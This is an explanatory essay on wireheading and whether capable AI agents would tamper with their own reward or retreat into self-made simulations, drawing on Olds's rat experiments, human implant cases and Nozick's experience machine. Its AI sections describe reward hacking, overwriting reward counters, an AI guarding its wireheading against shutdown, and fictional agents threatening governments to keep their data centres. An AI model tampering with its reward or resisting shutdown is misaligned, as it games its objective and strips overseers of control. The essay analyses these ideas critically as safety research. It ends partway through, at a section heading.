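# Wireheading and self-made simulations: whether capable goal-directed agents would retreat into environments that satisfy their own reward

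## What wireheading is, and the argument that capable agents would retreat into it

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the mechanism that issues it, or on that mechanism's inputs, without achieving what the reward is meant to track. The word comes from science fiction, and researchers now apply it to laboratory animals, people and artificial intelligence (AI). In AI, it has led to the retreat argument, a claim about how very capable systems would behave. In its simplest form, the argument is that a capable agent tries to maximize some quantity and, once it is clever enough, will find that it can set the quantity directly, perhaps by building a simulated world in which its goal is easy to meet. On this argument, the agent will do so because that is easier, and will then leave the outside world alone.

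If the argument is sound, a well-known fear about AI is unfounded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to amass paperclips. It improves itself, resists every attempt to divert it, and eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. According to the retreat argument, such a machine would never get that far, because storing a large number in its own memory would do just as well. Some safety research would also look counterproductive, because making AI systems indifferent to tampering with their own reward would prevent a harmless failure while leaving harmful ones possible.

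### Reward and its relatives in a chess program

Several technical terms in this debate sound alike, and the argument depends on distinguishing them. An example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro is enough to do this. In 2008 he described a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as it can over its future, and which keeps a tally of its wins in memory. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the passage at length.

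Suppose the program learns by playing. After each game it receives a reward, which is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The routine that inspects the final position and issues the reward is the reward function. The term covers both the rule (checkmate earns 1, a draw earns 0) and the device that carries it out. The counter adds up the rewards so far.

The program chooses its moves with a policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. In modern systems, the policy is a trained neural network. The program may also have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a position, such as 0.9 when it is a queen ahead and 0.2 when it is a rook behind. Its world model predicts how its surroundings behave. A narrow world model covers only the board and predicts, for example, that a pawn will recapture if the knight takes the bishop. A wider one also covers the computer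 the program runs on, including the memory cell that holds the counter. Only a program with the wider model can predict what editing that cell would do.

A utility function ranks outcomes, and an agent that has one uses it to judge plans, whether or not the agent ever receives a reward. The program could rank futures higher when it wins more games. It could instead rank them higher when the counter is higher. In ordinary play both rankings lead to the same moves, so an observer could not tell from the games which one the program had.

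Maximizing the win counter and winning games call for different actions once the program can write to its own memory. Suppose the program wins nine games in ten and has a thousand left to play, so honest play will produce about 900 wins. A 32-bit counter can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. Suppose also that an attempt to overwrite the counter succeeds only one time in a hundred, and that after a failure the operators reset it to zero and switch the program off. The attempt then gives an expected count of about 43 million, compared with 900 for honest play. But it gives at most 9 expected wins, because the program plays its remaining games only if the attempt succeeds.

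Writers often switch between the two rankings without saying so. Hein de Haan's article for Towards Data Science, *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence*, first gives the paperclip machine one goal, to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. It then restates the goal "in more theoretical terms" as a reward function that gives higher rewards for more paperclips. The restatement is harmless as long as the machine cannot access the device that gives the rewards.

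### Four shortcuts

A program that can access the device can cheat in more than one way. The crudest is to overwrite the stored count with its maximum value. The rule for what counts as a win stays the same, but it is no longer applied to anything.

The program could instead replace the reward function with one that counts every game as a win, or one that returns the largest number the machine can hold whatever happens on the board. The counter would then increase through the normal process.

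The program can falsify the inputs and leave both the counter and the rule intact. If the routine reads the board through a camera, the program can put a picture of checkmate in front of the lens, and a sound reward function will issue a 1 even though no game was played.

The last shortcut is to build a simulated world in which the goal is met. The program creates artificial opponents that always blunder, and beats millions of them. In a reader's comment on *The Last Paperclip*, another LessWrong story, the paperclip machine simulates a universe where it can make infinitely many paperclips, and keeps the simulation running as long as possible.

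Simulation is the hardest of these to classify. An agent whose goal is to make real paperclips has no reason to simulate them, unless it mistakes the simulated ones for real ones. But a chess game against a simulated opponent is still a real chess game. A program that beats weak opponents it created has done what its designers asked if they wanted only wins, but has collected the reward without achieving the goal if they wanted it to beat human players. For most goals, nobody has specified whether success in a simulation counts.

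Definitions of wireheading differ in how many of these shortcuts they cover. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes an agent with a counter in its head that determines how satisfied it is. The agent is wireheaded if something raises the counter directly. This description fits the overwritten number best. LessWrong's entry on the term allows a wider sense that includes any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things we value. AISafety.info also lists an overlapping term, reward tampering, which means changing the reward function, the feedback that trains it or the inputs it reads. Wireheading can also refer to something an AI does to humans. For instance, an AI with the goal of making humans happy might pump them full of heroin. The retreat argument has no bearing on that worry, which is about what AI might do to people.

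Reward hacking is scoring well by any route the designers did not intend, and wireheading is the special case in which a program interferes with the scoring itself. If the chess program can choose its opponents, it might learn to play only beginners, or find a rival program that crashes in one particular opening and so forfeits. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the routine that awards the wins is working as designed. Such loopholes occur whether people write the objective by hand or train it from data, and a program can exploit them without representing that it has a reward function. The line between wireheading and other reward hacking is not always sharp, as when a program crashes the tournament server so that the server logs a win. The distinction matters for the retreat argument because a program that seeks out beginners must keep finding them, and only a program that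 controls its own score might have no further need to deal with the world.

### Where the word comes from

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term in *Death by Ecstasy*, a novella first published in *Galaxy* in January 1969 as *The Organleggers*. The detective, Gil Hamilton, goes to a locked apartment in Los Angeles where a former crewmate has died with a "droud" plugged into his head. The droud is a transformer that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre, and the man appears to have starved while the current ran. In Niven's stories, the idea comes from laboratory experiments in which rats pressed levers to send current into their own brains.

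Elsewhere in the same fictional universe, wireheads usually die because they neglect their basic needs, and this evolutionary pressure removes people without self-control from the population. Niven thus described both the easy pleasure and the withdrawal from life that the retreat argument needs, but he also complicated the argument, because in his stories the people who do not plug themselves in outlast those who do.

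A second work of fiction, *The Futurological Congress* (1971) by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, deals more directly with machines. Its narrator reads a history of computers that grew cunning as they grew intelligent. According to this history, a dull machine does what its owner tells it to do, but a smart one first works out whether it would be easier to perform the task or get out of it, a tendency called Chapulier's Rule, or the law of least resistance.

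### The Lebowski theorem

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Harvard, gave the idea its best-known wording in a tweet. He wrote that no superintelligent AI is going to "bother with a task that is harder than ...", and called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It was circulating by April 2018, when Handelman (2018) reposted it on a security blog under the title *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., 'The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence'*. The theorem has no proof, and the tweet was half a joke. The blogger Jason Kottke called it tongue-in-cheek in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. He read it as a reply to Bostrom, in which the paperclip machine would foresee how long and difficult its task was and medicate itself into no longer caring about paperclips. Kottke also noticed the resemblance to Lem.

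The LessWrong post *The Lebowski Theorem* turns the joke into a serious argument. Its example goes back to 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and would take that happiness as their basic value. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, since nothing in its training would have taught it that these do not count. *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that the machine would have no reason to convert the solar system, because it could make its cameras transmit pictures of smiles at the maximum rate, raise the smile count directly, or edit its code so that the utility function always returns the largest possible integer. Any of these would be faster and less risky. The post claims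 more generally that, for every catastrophe one can think up, the machine could wirehead sooner and with better odds of success.

Most safety researchers reject the theorem, the post reports, because they think an agent judges a plan by the goal it has when it makes the plan. A machine whose goal is to win chess games would therefore see no benefit in tampering with the counter that records its wins. The post offers two answers in the theorem's defense. The first is that nobody gave the machine a preference for real wins. Its designers gave it a definition of winning and a counter, and rewarded it for making the counter go up. It may understand that it is cheating and have no reason to care. The second is that the critics are inconsistent. They hold that it is extremely hard to build dependable safeguards into a machine's goals, yet they assume that "winning a game of chess" will be so firmly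 established as a goal that the machine rejects every fake win. The post closes the exchange with the critics' response that there will be many chances to get the safeguards wrong and that any one failure could be catastrophic.

The charge of inconsistency has some force against anyone who expects the machine to end up with exactly the goal its designers had in mind, but much less against the possibility that training produces a third goal, which could be badly wrong without being the machine's own reward. A reader of the post suggested that the machine's goal might merely correlate with its reward, and that it would then fill the universe with boards piled high with microscopic chess pieces, or with computers endlessly simulating the final move of a game.

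Other readers objected to the wording. One pointed out that "bother" and "harder" suggest a lazy machine, and that plenty of people pursue goals far more difficult than getting hold of drugs. The objection is fair, because an agent that maximises a total has no reason to save effort unless effort lowers the total. In the chess example, the edit came out ahead because its payoff was enormous, even though it was unlikely to succeed. Another reader proposed a weaker theorem, in which the AI looks for the easiest hack that it does not perceive as a hack. That version is more plausible but less comforting, since such a machine would still be acting in the world and looking for loopholes.

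One reader had seen the theorem offered as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. On this account, they may all have wireheaded themselves. The reader doubted it for a reason already found in Niven, that if many members of a civilisation drop out, those who don't will inherit it. A similar selection would apply to AI systems, because developers have little use for a system that stops working and would build another.

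### An invented rule about simulations

Bach's sentence is about hacking a reward function and doesn't mention simulated worlds. The fullest statement of the version with simulations is a work of fiction, the LessWrong short story *The shape of heaven*. Its characters stand in a kind of lobby and compare how things went in their worlds, and one of them describes how AI turned out in his.

In 2028 a small company launches UNIVERSE, a virtual environment where people can send their AI agents on holiday. It adapts to whatever makes the agents appear to feel pleasure, and they may modify it as they grow more sophisticated. After human-level AI arrives in 2032, visiting agents stay there and leave copies of themselves behind to do their old jobs. Agents elsewhere begin looking up UNIVERSE in the middle of unrelated tasks. In 2040 the agents jointly offer to help humanity build a heaven on Earth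 in return for help building their own, and frightened governments build data centres as fast as they can. Two years later a cyberattack shuts down every agent above a certain level of intelligence except those that run UNIVERSE. In their last message, the agents threaten to retaliate against anyone who invades. From then on, any new model that reaches that level finds out what happened and uploads itself too.

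The people in the story explain all this by "Keyowdusk's rule", named after a character who had posted the reasoning on social media in 2024. According to the rule, intelligent minds try to optimise their value function (called the utility function above) by creating environments in which it is optimised. More intelligent minds create better environments, and the better the environment, the more completely they become addicted to it. All sufficiently intelligent agents therefore end up addicted to simulations they made themselves. The public in the story celebrates the rule for saving civilisation from the paperclip machine.

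The argument for the rule fails at an early step. An agent can meet a goal by creating an environment only if the goal can be met inside that environment. Many people want suffering they will never witness to end, and no simulation, however good, would end it. The argument also assumes at the end that the agent would become addicted, without showing that doing well in an environment makes an agent unable to leave it.

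### The argument in four premises

The retreat argument that combines these versions needs four premises. All four must hold for every sufficiently capable agent, because a single powerful exception would bring back the danger.

1. *What the agent pursues is a quantity recorded in or near it.* The best support would be an agent that goes on working for the number in a situation where the number and the achievement have come apart. An agent that understood it could have the number for nothing, and passed it up, would count against the premise. So would an agent with no such number. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, observes that the comparison with the wired-up rat is exact for agents that learn from a reward signal, and that for agents without one there can be no comparison so precise. Many trained networks are in an in-between position,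 with a reward during training and none afterwards.

2. *Setting the quantity is easier than earning it.* A counter in memory that the program has permission to edit would bear this out. But the number may be out of reach. Abe Dillon, in a comment on LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997: its whole environment was a chessboard, and no amount of computing power would have enabled it to blackmail its programmers. Deep Blue had no model of its programmers either, so the example is some distance from the agents that Bach was joking about. It does establish that skill at a task brings no access to the scorekeeping. For an agent that does have access, the cost of an edit includes whatever it takes to keep people from undoing it.

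3. *The agent can discover the shortcut, and would choose it by its own standards.* These are separate matters. A system that stumbles on a way to alter its score, and repeats it because training reinforces whatever scored well, has discovered the shortcut without ever having weighed it up. An agent into whose head somebody else has put a wire has not chosen anything. The premise calls for an agent that foresees what the tampering will do and prefers the result by the ranking it already has. An agent that foresaw the same result and turned it down, or took steps to prevent it, would be strong evidence the other way.

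4. *Afterwards the agent needs little from the world.* An agent that set its reward to the maximum and then did nothing more would bear this out, and AISafety.info grants that such an outcome could be benign. The same article points to the alternative, in which a powerful AI acts to make sure that nobody interrupts its wireheading. A machine that hacks its reward and sits back, as a reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* remarked, can expect its owners to turn it off within days, whereas one that first builds a second AI to look after it could stay at maximum reward until the sun burns out. Even the agents of *The shape of heaven*, who want nothing except to be left in their simulation, need electricity and data centres, and they get them by frightening governments. What would tell against the premise, then, is an agent that has its reward in hand and goes on gathering resources to protect it.

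## Animals and patients able to stimulate their own reward circuits

The laboratory experiments behind Niven's droud began in late 1953 at McGill University in Montreal. James Olds, a psychologist on a postdoctoral fellowship, noticed that a rat with a misplaced electrode in its brain kept returning to the spot where he had stimulated it with a weak current. He and Peter Milner, a graduate student, then gave other rats a lever that switched on the current. Pressing the lever gave a rat the effect of a reward without the food, water or mate that normally produces it, which is wireheading in its original sense. Because this shortcut physically existed, experimenters could count how often the animals took it and observe what they gave up for it.

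### The misplaced electrode

Olds knew a lot about learning but very little about brains. He meant to study the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain that helps control sleep and waking, and Milner taught him to implant electrodes there. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, reports that an X-ray of the skull showed the electrode in Olds's first rat far forward of its target. The rat died before the tests were over, and nobody could recover its brain to see exactly where the tip had been.

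Olds expected the current, if anything, to drive the rat away. A group at Yale had seen animals avoid brain stimulation earlier that year, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a report from his laboratory in the 1960s. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds (1956) described putting the rat in a large box with corners labelled A to D and stimulating it whenever it went to corner A. The rat came back several times, then went elsewhere and fell asleep. The next day it seemed even more interested in the corner. Thompson (1999) reprints the passage in *James Olds*.

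Olds took this for curiosity until he tried to lure the rat away. He stimulated its brain for every step it took towards corner B, and it reached the corner within five minutes. On a T-shaped platform, it learned to turn right for the current, and eventually to turn left when he reversed the rule. Finally, he withheld food for 24 hours, put mash in both arms of the T and stimulated the rat halfway down the right arm. It learned to run to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

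Milner then built a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that an animal can press to get a reward, because the laboratory did not own one. The first rat in the box took two to five minutes to learn what the lever did, and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenter started it pressing again.

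Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on 15 rats, most of them with electrodes in different places. On each day of testing, a rat had three hours with the current on and then half an hour with it off. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. The results, as given in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, were these:

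| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
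| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Seven of the 15 rats clearly worked for the current. They were the four with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the forebrain, the two with electrodes in the cingulate cortex, and the one with an electrode in the mammillothalamic tract. The ranges for the tegmentum, part of the midbrain, are too wide to interpret. Three rats seemed indifferent. Another three hardly touched the lever while the current was on, and two of those pressed it a fair amount once the current was off, so the current was probably unpleasant to them. The scoring measures whether a rat stayed at the lever but not how hard it worked there, since one press in half a minute counts as much as fifty.

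### Thousands of presses an hour

Later experiments measured how often rats pressed the lever. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat whose lever had no effect pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it stepped on the lever to look out of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, the rate was at least 200 presses an hour and depended heavily on the electrode's site. It was about 200 at the front of the forebrain and 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus. (The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger, thirst and sex.) In the posterior hypothalamus 5,000 was common, and one part of the tegmentum produced up to 7,000, or about two a second. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* gives a higher figure, 10,000 an hour, for the lateral hypothalamus.

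Rewarding sites were common. In an early attempt to sample sites at random, Olds placed 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain of rats. The rats worked to stimulate 36 of the points and avoided stimulation at 11, while the other 29 had no effect on motivation. Bursten and Delgado (1958), in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*, reported that stimulation was also rewarding in monkeys, and several groups found the same in cats.

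Some colleagues suspected that the current merely excited the animals, and that an agitated rat in a small box would press a large lever whether or not it wanted the stimulation. Others thought that each shock might leave an unpleasant after-effect, like an itch, which the next shock relieved. Olds tested both explanations with a maze that had a lever at the end. The rats had no stimulation overnight, so on the first run of the day they had no recent shock to excite them or leave an after-effect. As they learned to go straight to the lever, the time for that first run fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth.

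To test how strongly rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds put a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. Each lever worked three times, after which the rat had to cross the grid to get more. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone a day without eating endured for food. In some cases the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as hunger. A later article by Olds, also called *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, gives the figure as four times as much shock.

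The common claim that animals never get enough brain stimulation is true only for some electrode sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day. Other rats with forebrain electrodes also slowed down early.

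### Whether the rats starved themselves

In Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), rats had one opportunity a day to eat and chose brain stimulation instead, according to Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility*. Shizgal's review of the field, *Brain Stimulation Reward*, notes that the rats could get food only in the chamber where strong stimulation was also available. The popular claim that a rat with a lever will ignore the food beside it until it dies has a basis in this experiment, but the conditions were special.

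Olds's later article describes an experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day with a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the experimenters added a pedal for brain stimulation, the rats gave up food almost entirely and would have starved to death if the experimenters had not stepped in.

A rat in this position prefers electrical stimulation to food, even when it is very hungry. But the feeding schedule makes this preference much more dangerous than it would otherwise be. Delaying a meal by 45 minutes normally does an animal little harm, but here the rat lost a day's food, and nothing suggests that it could foresee this.

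The effect also depended on the electrode site. In the self-starvation studies, including Routtenberg and Lindy's, it was mostly confined to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the lateral hypothalamus. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with thirsty and with hungry rats. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and excluded six that pressed too little for the current. The remaining 16 spent half an hour a day, their only chance to drink, in a box with two levers on opposite walls, one for brain stimulation and one for water. Two weeks after the water test, they repeated it with food pellets.

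Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate. Seven of the rats that deprived themselves had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region where the fibres of the bundle converge. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. The self-depriving rats had also pressed faster for the current before they had to choose between it and food or water, so the strength of the reward, rather than the electrode's location itself, may explain the result.

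Rossi and Stutz then ruled out the possibility that the current simply suppressed hunger and thirst. They had recorded the timing of each rat's presses during the competition, and they now delivered the same pattern of stimulation while only the food or water lever worked. The rats did not eat or drink less when they received the stimulation without pressing for it. They went without food or water only when they had to choose between that and the stimulation.

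Rats with constant access to a lever that stimulates their brains have survived. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat stimulate itself around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and was still pressing when the experimenters stopped. To survive that long, it must have drunk, and presumably eaten, between presses.

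Rats will choose an ordinary reward over brain stimulation if the current is weak enough. In an experiment described in *On the neural computation of utility*, a rat could work for sugar or for bursts of stimulation. It chose the sugar almost every time when the bursts contained few pulses, and the stimulation when they contained more. The stimulation thus competes with other rewards on something like a common scale. The starvation experiments show that a strong current in the right part of the brain can outweigh food even when missing the meal is dangerous.

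### Mice that switch on dopamine neurons with light

An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so the early experiments could not show which neurons the animals were working to activate. Optogenetics lets researchers activate a single type of neuron. They use a virus to give those neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then insert an optical fibre into the brain and make them fire with flashes of laser light. Researchers usually target neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement, learning and motivation.

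Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, did this with eight mice and gave four others a fluorescent protein that does not make cells fire in response to light. Unlike the four controls, the eight learned to press a lever for five seconds of stimulation, though they were not hungry and had never received any other reward for pressing. The experimenters then ran two one-hour sessions almost back to back, and the mice pressed as much in the second as in the first, whereas food would have lost its attraction by then. Still, two hours is short compared with Olds's day-long sessions, in which some of his rats slowed down.

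When the number of presses required for each stimulation rose from one to three and then to five, the mice pressed more and received about the same number of stimulations. When the requirement rose by five presses after every stimulation, they soon cut back. When the lever stopped delivering stimulation, they gave up faster than animals usually do when food stops coming.

Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same short burst of current through an electrode, but one made the next burst slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. Over sessions of four and six hours, two rats switched back and forth and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. An animal that wanted as much stimulation as possible should have stayed at the first lever and driven the current to its maximum. The rats may have been avoiding discomfort rather than limiting reward, because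 a stronger current spreads further from the electrode tip and can reach cells whose stimulation is unpleasant. Olds found such cells mixed in with the rewarding ones in the middle hypothalamus.

Other experiments added punishment. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues found that some mice keep stimulating their dopamine neurons even when doing so also brings a foot shock, while others give up. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*. Their mice poked their noses into a hole to switch on a laser that stimulated the neurons. Once the mice had completed 11 training sessions and several more days of practice, the experimenters paired every third stimulation with a foot shock for one hour on each of three days. A clustering program then sorted the mice by their responses into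 19 that persisted and 19 that gave up.

The two groups differed in their response to punishment. They were equally sensitive to pain in a separate test, and they worked equally hard without shocks as the experimenters kept increasing the work required for stimulation. In one batch, 6 of 20 mice persisted, and in another, 12 of 24 did. Yang and colleagues then gave the first batch a drug that quietened cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals react to threats. The number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16. Activating the same region in the second batch reduced the number from 12 to 7. Neither treatment changed how much the mice worked for the laser when there was no shock. So whether an animal keeps stimulating itself depends on how it responds to punishment as well as on the strength of the reward.

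### Patients with electrodes

From the 1950s, surgeons also implanted electrodes in people. According to Olds's later article, they did so for severe psychosis, intractable pain and Parkinson's disease, and to give temporary relief to cancer patients who had been on morphine. He thought the reports were consistently favourable, though often confused. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* mentions "extreme euphoria" from electrodes thought to be in the most rewarding pathway, milder feelings of well-being from others, and several patients who said they wanted to marry the investigator.

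In the best-known case, published in 1972, the Tulane University psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man he called B-19, who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button on a portable unit. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. He protested whenever the staff took the unit away, and pleaded to use it a few more times.

Heath was trying to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual, and as part of the treatment he arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. Ethicists have criticised brain-stimulation experiments of this period as dubious even by the standards of the time. The case is also weaker evidence because B-19 was a psychiatric patient and Heath, who recorded his pleasure, was trying to prove that pleasure from an electrode could change his desires. These problems cast more doubt on conclusions about how good the stimulation felt than on the report that B-19 pleaded for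 more.

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current at home. When her use was at its worst, she did this all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

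This case comes close to the withdrawal that the retreat argument predicts, and the patient understood what the device was doing. But it is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is among people with implants. Her requests to her family also complicate it, because part of the time she judged the stimulation by its effect on the rest of her life and tried to put it out of reach.

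### "Wanting" and "liking"

Olds's phrase "pleasure centers" assumes that an animal repeats an action because the result feels good. Shizgal questions this assumption. Much of the brain's control of action happens outside awareness, so lever pressing alone does not show that a rat enjoys the current.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into two processes, "wanting" and "liking". "Wanting" draws an animal's attention to a stimulus and makes the animal pursue it. "Liking" is the response to the reward once it arrives, which a person feels as pleasure if it becomes conscious. Berridge and Robinson put the words in quotation marks because they infer both processes from behaviour, without assuming that the animal feels anything. On their view, dopamine is essential to "wanting" but not to "liking", and a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain is an example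 of "wanting".

Part of their evidence comes from studies of eating. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that rats stimulated themselves at high rates through every electrode that made them eat. If stimulation made food more enjoyable, it should also strengthen the reactions rats show to tastes they enjoy, such as licking their lips after sugar. In the experiments Shizgal reviews, stimulation did not strengthen these reactions and sometimes weakened them.

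Evidence from people also suggests that craving a drug is distinct from enjoying it. Long-term drug users often say they still crave a drug that no longer makes them high. In an experiment by Marco Leyton and colleagues, partly blocking dopamine production reduced people's craving for a drug without consistently reducing the euphoria they reported.

Rossi and colleagues tested the pleasure explanation more directly. They gave four mice a lever that kept the laser on for as long as it was held down. If the stimulation felt good, the mice should have learned to hold the lever longer, but over six sessions they held it for less and less time. Rossi and colleagues concluded that the stimulation was not immediately pleasant, though they allowed that the pleasure might come later, or from the sharp drop in dopamine when the light went off. With only four mice, the result is suggestive at best.

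The distinction is still disputed. Roy Wise, who has long studied dopamine and reward, contests Berridge's reading of the eating experiments. The patients' reports of pleasure are also hard to dismiss altogether, although Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have challenged the usual interpretation of them. But the animal experiments can be explained without pleasure, so a machine would not need to feel anything to behave like Olds's rats. This matters because the retreat argument often relies on the idea of endless bliss to seem plausible.

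A theory from machine learning explains how electrical stimulation could act as a reward. In temporal-difference learning, an agent corrects its value estimates using the prediction error, the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Recordings from monkeys suggest that brief bursts of firing in dopamine neurons carry a signal of this kind. If so, an electrode that triggers such a burst produces the signal for a better-than-expected outcome, whatever has actually happened.

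Suppose a rat corrects its estimate of a lever's value by a tenth of the error each time, and a food pellet is worth 1. The first pellet raises the estimate for the food lever from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. The error shrinks as the estimate approaches 1, and learning stops. Suppose instead that the electrode produces an error of 1 at every press, however much the rat already expects. The estimate for that lever rises by 0.1 each time. After a hundred presses it is 10, ten times the value of food, and still rising. Shizgal describes the rat, on this theory, as the victim of a "hallucination of value".

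The simple version doesn't explain why rats with long experience still choose a stronger current over a weaker one. Connections between neurons cannot strengthen forever, so the estimate must eventually reach a ceiling. Any current strong enough to trigger the burst should eventually raise the estimate to that ceiling, leaving an experienced rat with no preference. As a possible repair, Shizgal suggests that the brain's own prediction could gradually cancel the burst and stop learning, since electrical stimulation seems to reach the dopamine neurons through other cells. Stimulating the dopamine neurons directly with light would be a good test of the theory, because the resulting burst should be much harder to cancel.

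### What this means for the first three premises

The first premise of the retreat argument is that an agent pursues a quantity recorded in or near it. A hungry rat that passes up food for the current looks like a clear example, because it follows the reward signal even when the signal no longer tracks what it normally does. Olds's first lever-pressing rat also fits the premise. It gave up after about seven presses once the current was turned off, so the current had kept it at the lever, not the habit of pressing.

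But the prediction-error theory allows another reading. The rat may have no goal that refers to its dopamine. On this reading, the rat has learned from the signal that the lever is extremely valuable, and it pursues the lever as it would pursue food. Similarly, if someone tampered with the routine that trains the chess program's value function, the program might play a worthless opening because it greatly overrated the positions that follow. Both readings predict that the rat will press the lever, but they differ about an agent that understands its own reward mechanism and has not yet tampered with it, because only an agent that pursues the signal itself would have a reason to start tampering.

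The second premise, that setting the quantity is easier than earning it, held in these experiments because the experimenters made stimulation easy to get. They drilled the skull, placed the electrode, and connected it to a lever that a rat could press in a fraction of a second. Even then, placing the electrode well was at first a matter of luck, and at many sites the current did nothing or drove the animal away. Stimulation also became less appealing when it carried a risk or took more effort. Some of Yang and colleagues' mice gave up the laser for fear of a mild shock, and Rossi and colleagues' mice lost interest when each stimulation required more presses than the last.

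As for the third premise, the animals discovered the shortcut only in a weak sense. No rat designed the electrode or worked out what the lever would do before pressing it. In Olds's box a rat stepped on the lever by accident while looking out of the opening, and in his first experiment Olds pressed the button himself. The animals chose the stimulation only after they had felt it. The choice was a real one for eight rats, which ate normally when the stimulation was free but went hungry when they had to choose between it and food. An agent that tampers with its reward because it foresees the result would need to make that choice before experiencing the result.

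The patients could understand in advance what an electrode might do, but they had accepted it as a treatment and demanded more stimulation after trying it. B-19 wanted to keep the stimulation. Portenoy's patient both wanted it and wanted to be rid of it, and the stimulation may have influenced both wishes. Researchers would need to ask people before any stimulation begins to find out what they would choose by their existing standards.

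## People offered a simulated life: the experience machine

The animals and patients with electrodes chose stimulation only after they had felt it, but Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to choose in advance. He imagined a machine that could stimulate the brain to produce any experience a person wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user would float in a tank and believe the experiences were real. Every two years the user would come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences from a large library. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life, and expected them to say no.

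Nozick used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If the theory were true, plugging in would be best for almost everyone. Nozick gave three reasons to refuse. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

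He then imagined two improvements, a transformation machine that would turn people into whoever they wanted to be and a result machine that would produce in the world whatever results they would have produced themselves. He found these machines disturbing too, because they would live people's lives for them.

In a second version, from 1989, the user enters the machine for the rest of his life and forgets having done so. Nozick compared him to a man who is happy only because he never learns that his friends snicker at his art, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few people would wish such a life on their own children. The man is happy because he believes he is loved, and he wants that belief to be true. Nozick did not object to a short stay in the machine, which might teach the user something or give him harmless pleasure.

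### Wanting a fact and wanting an experience

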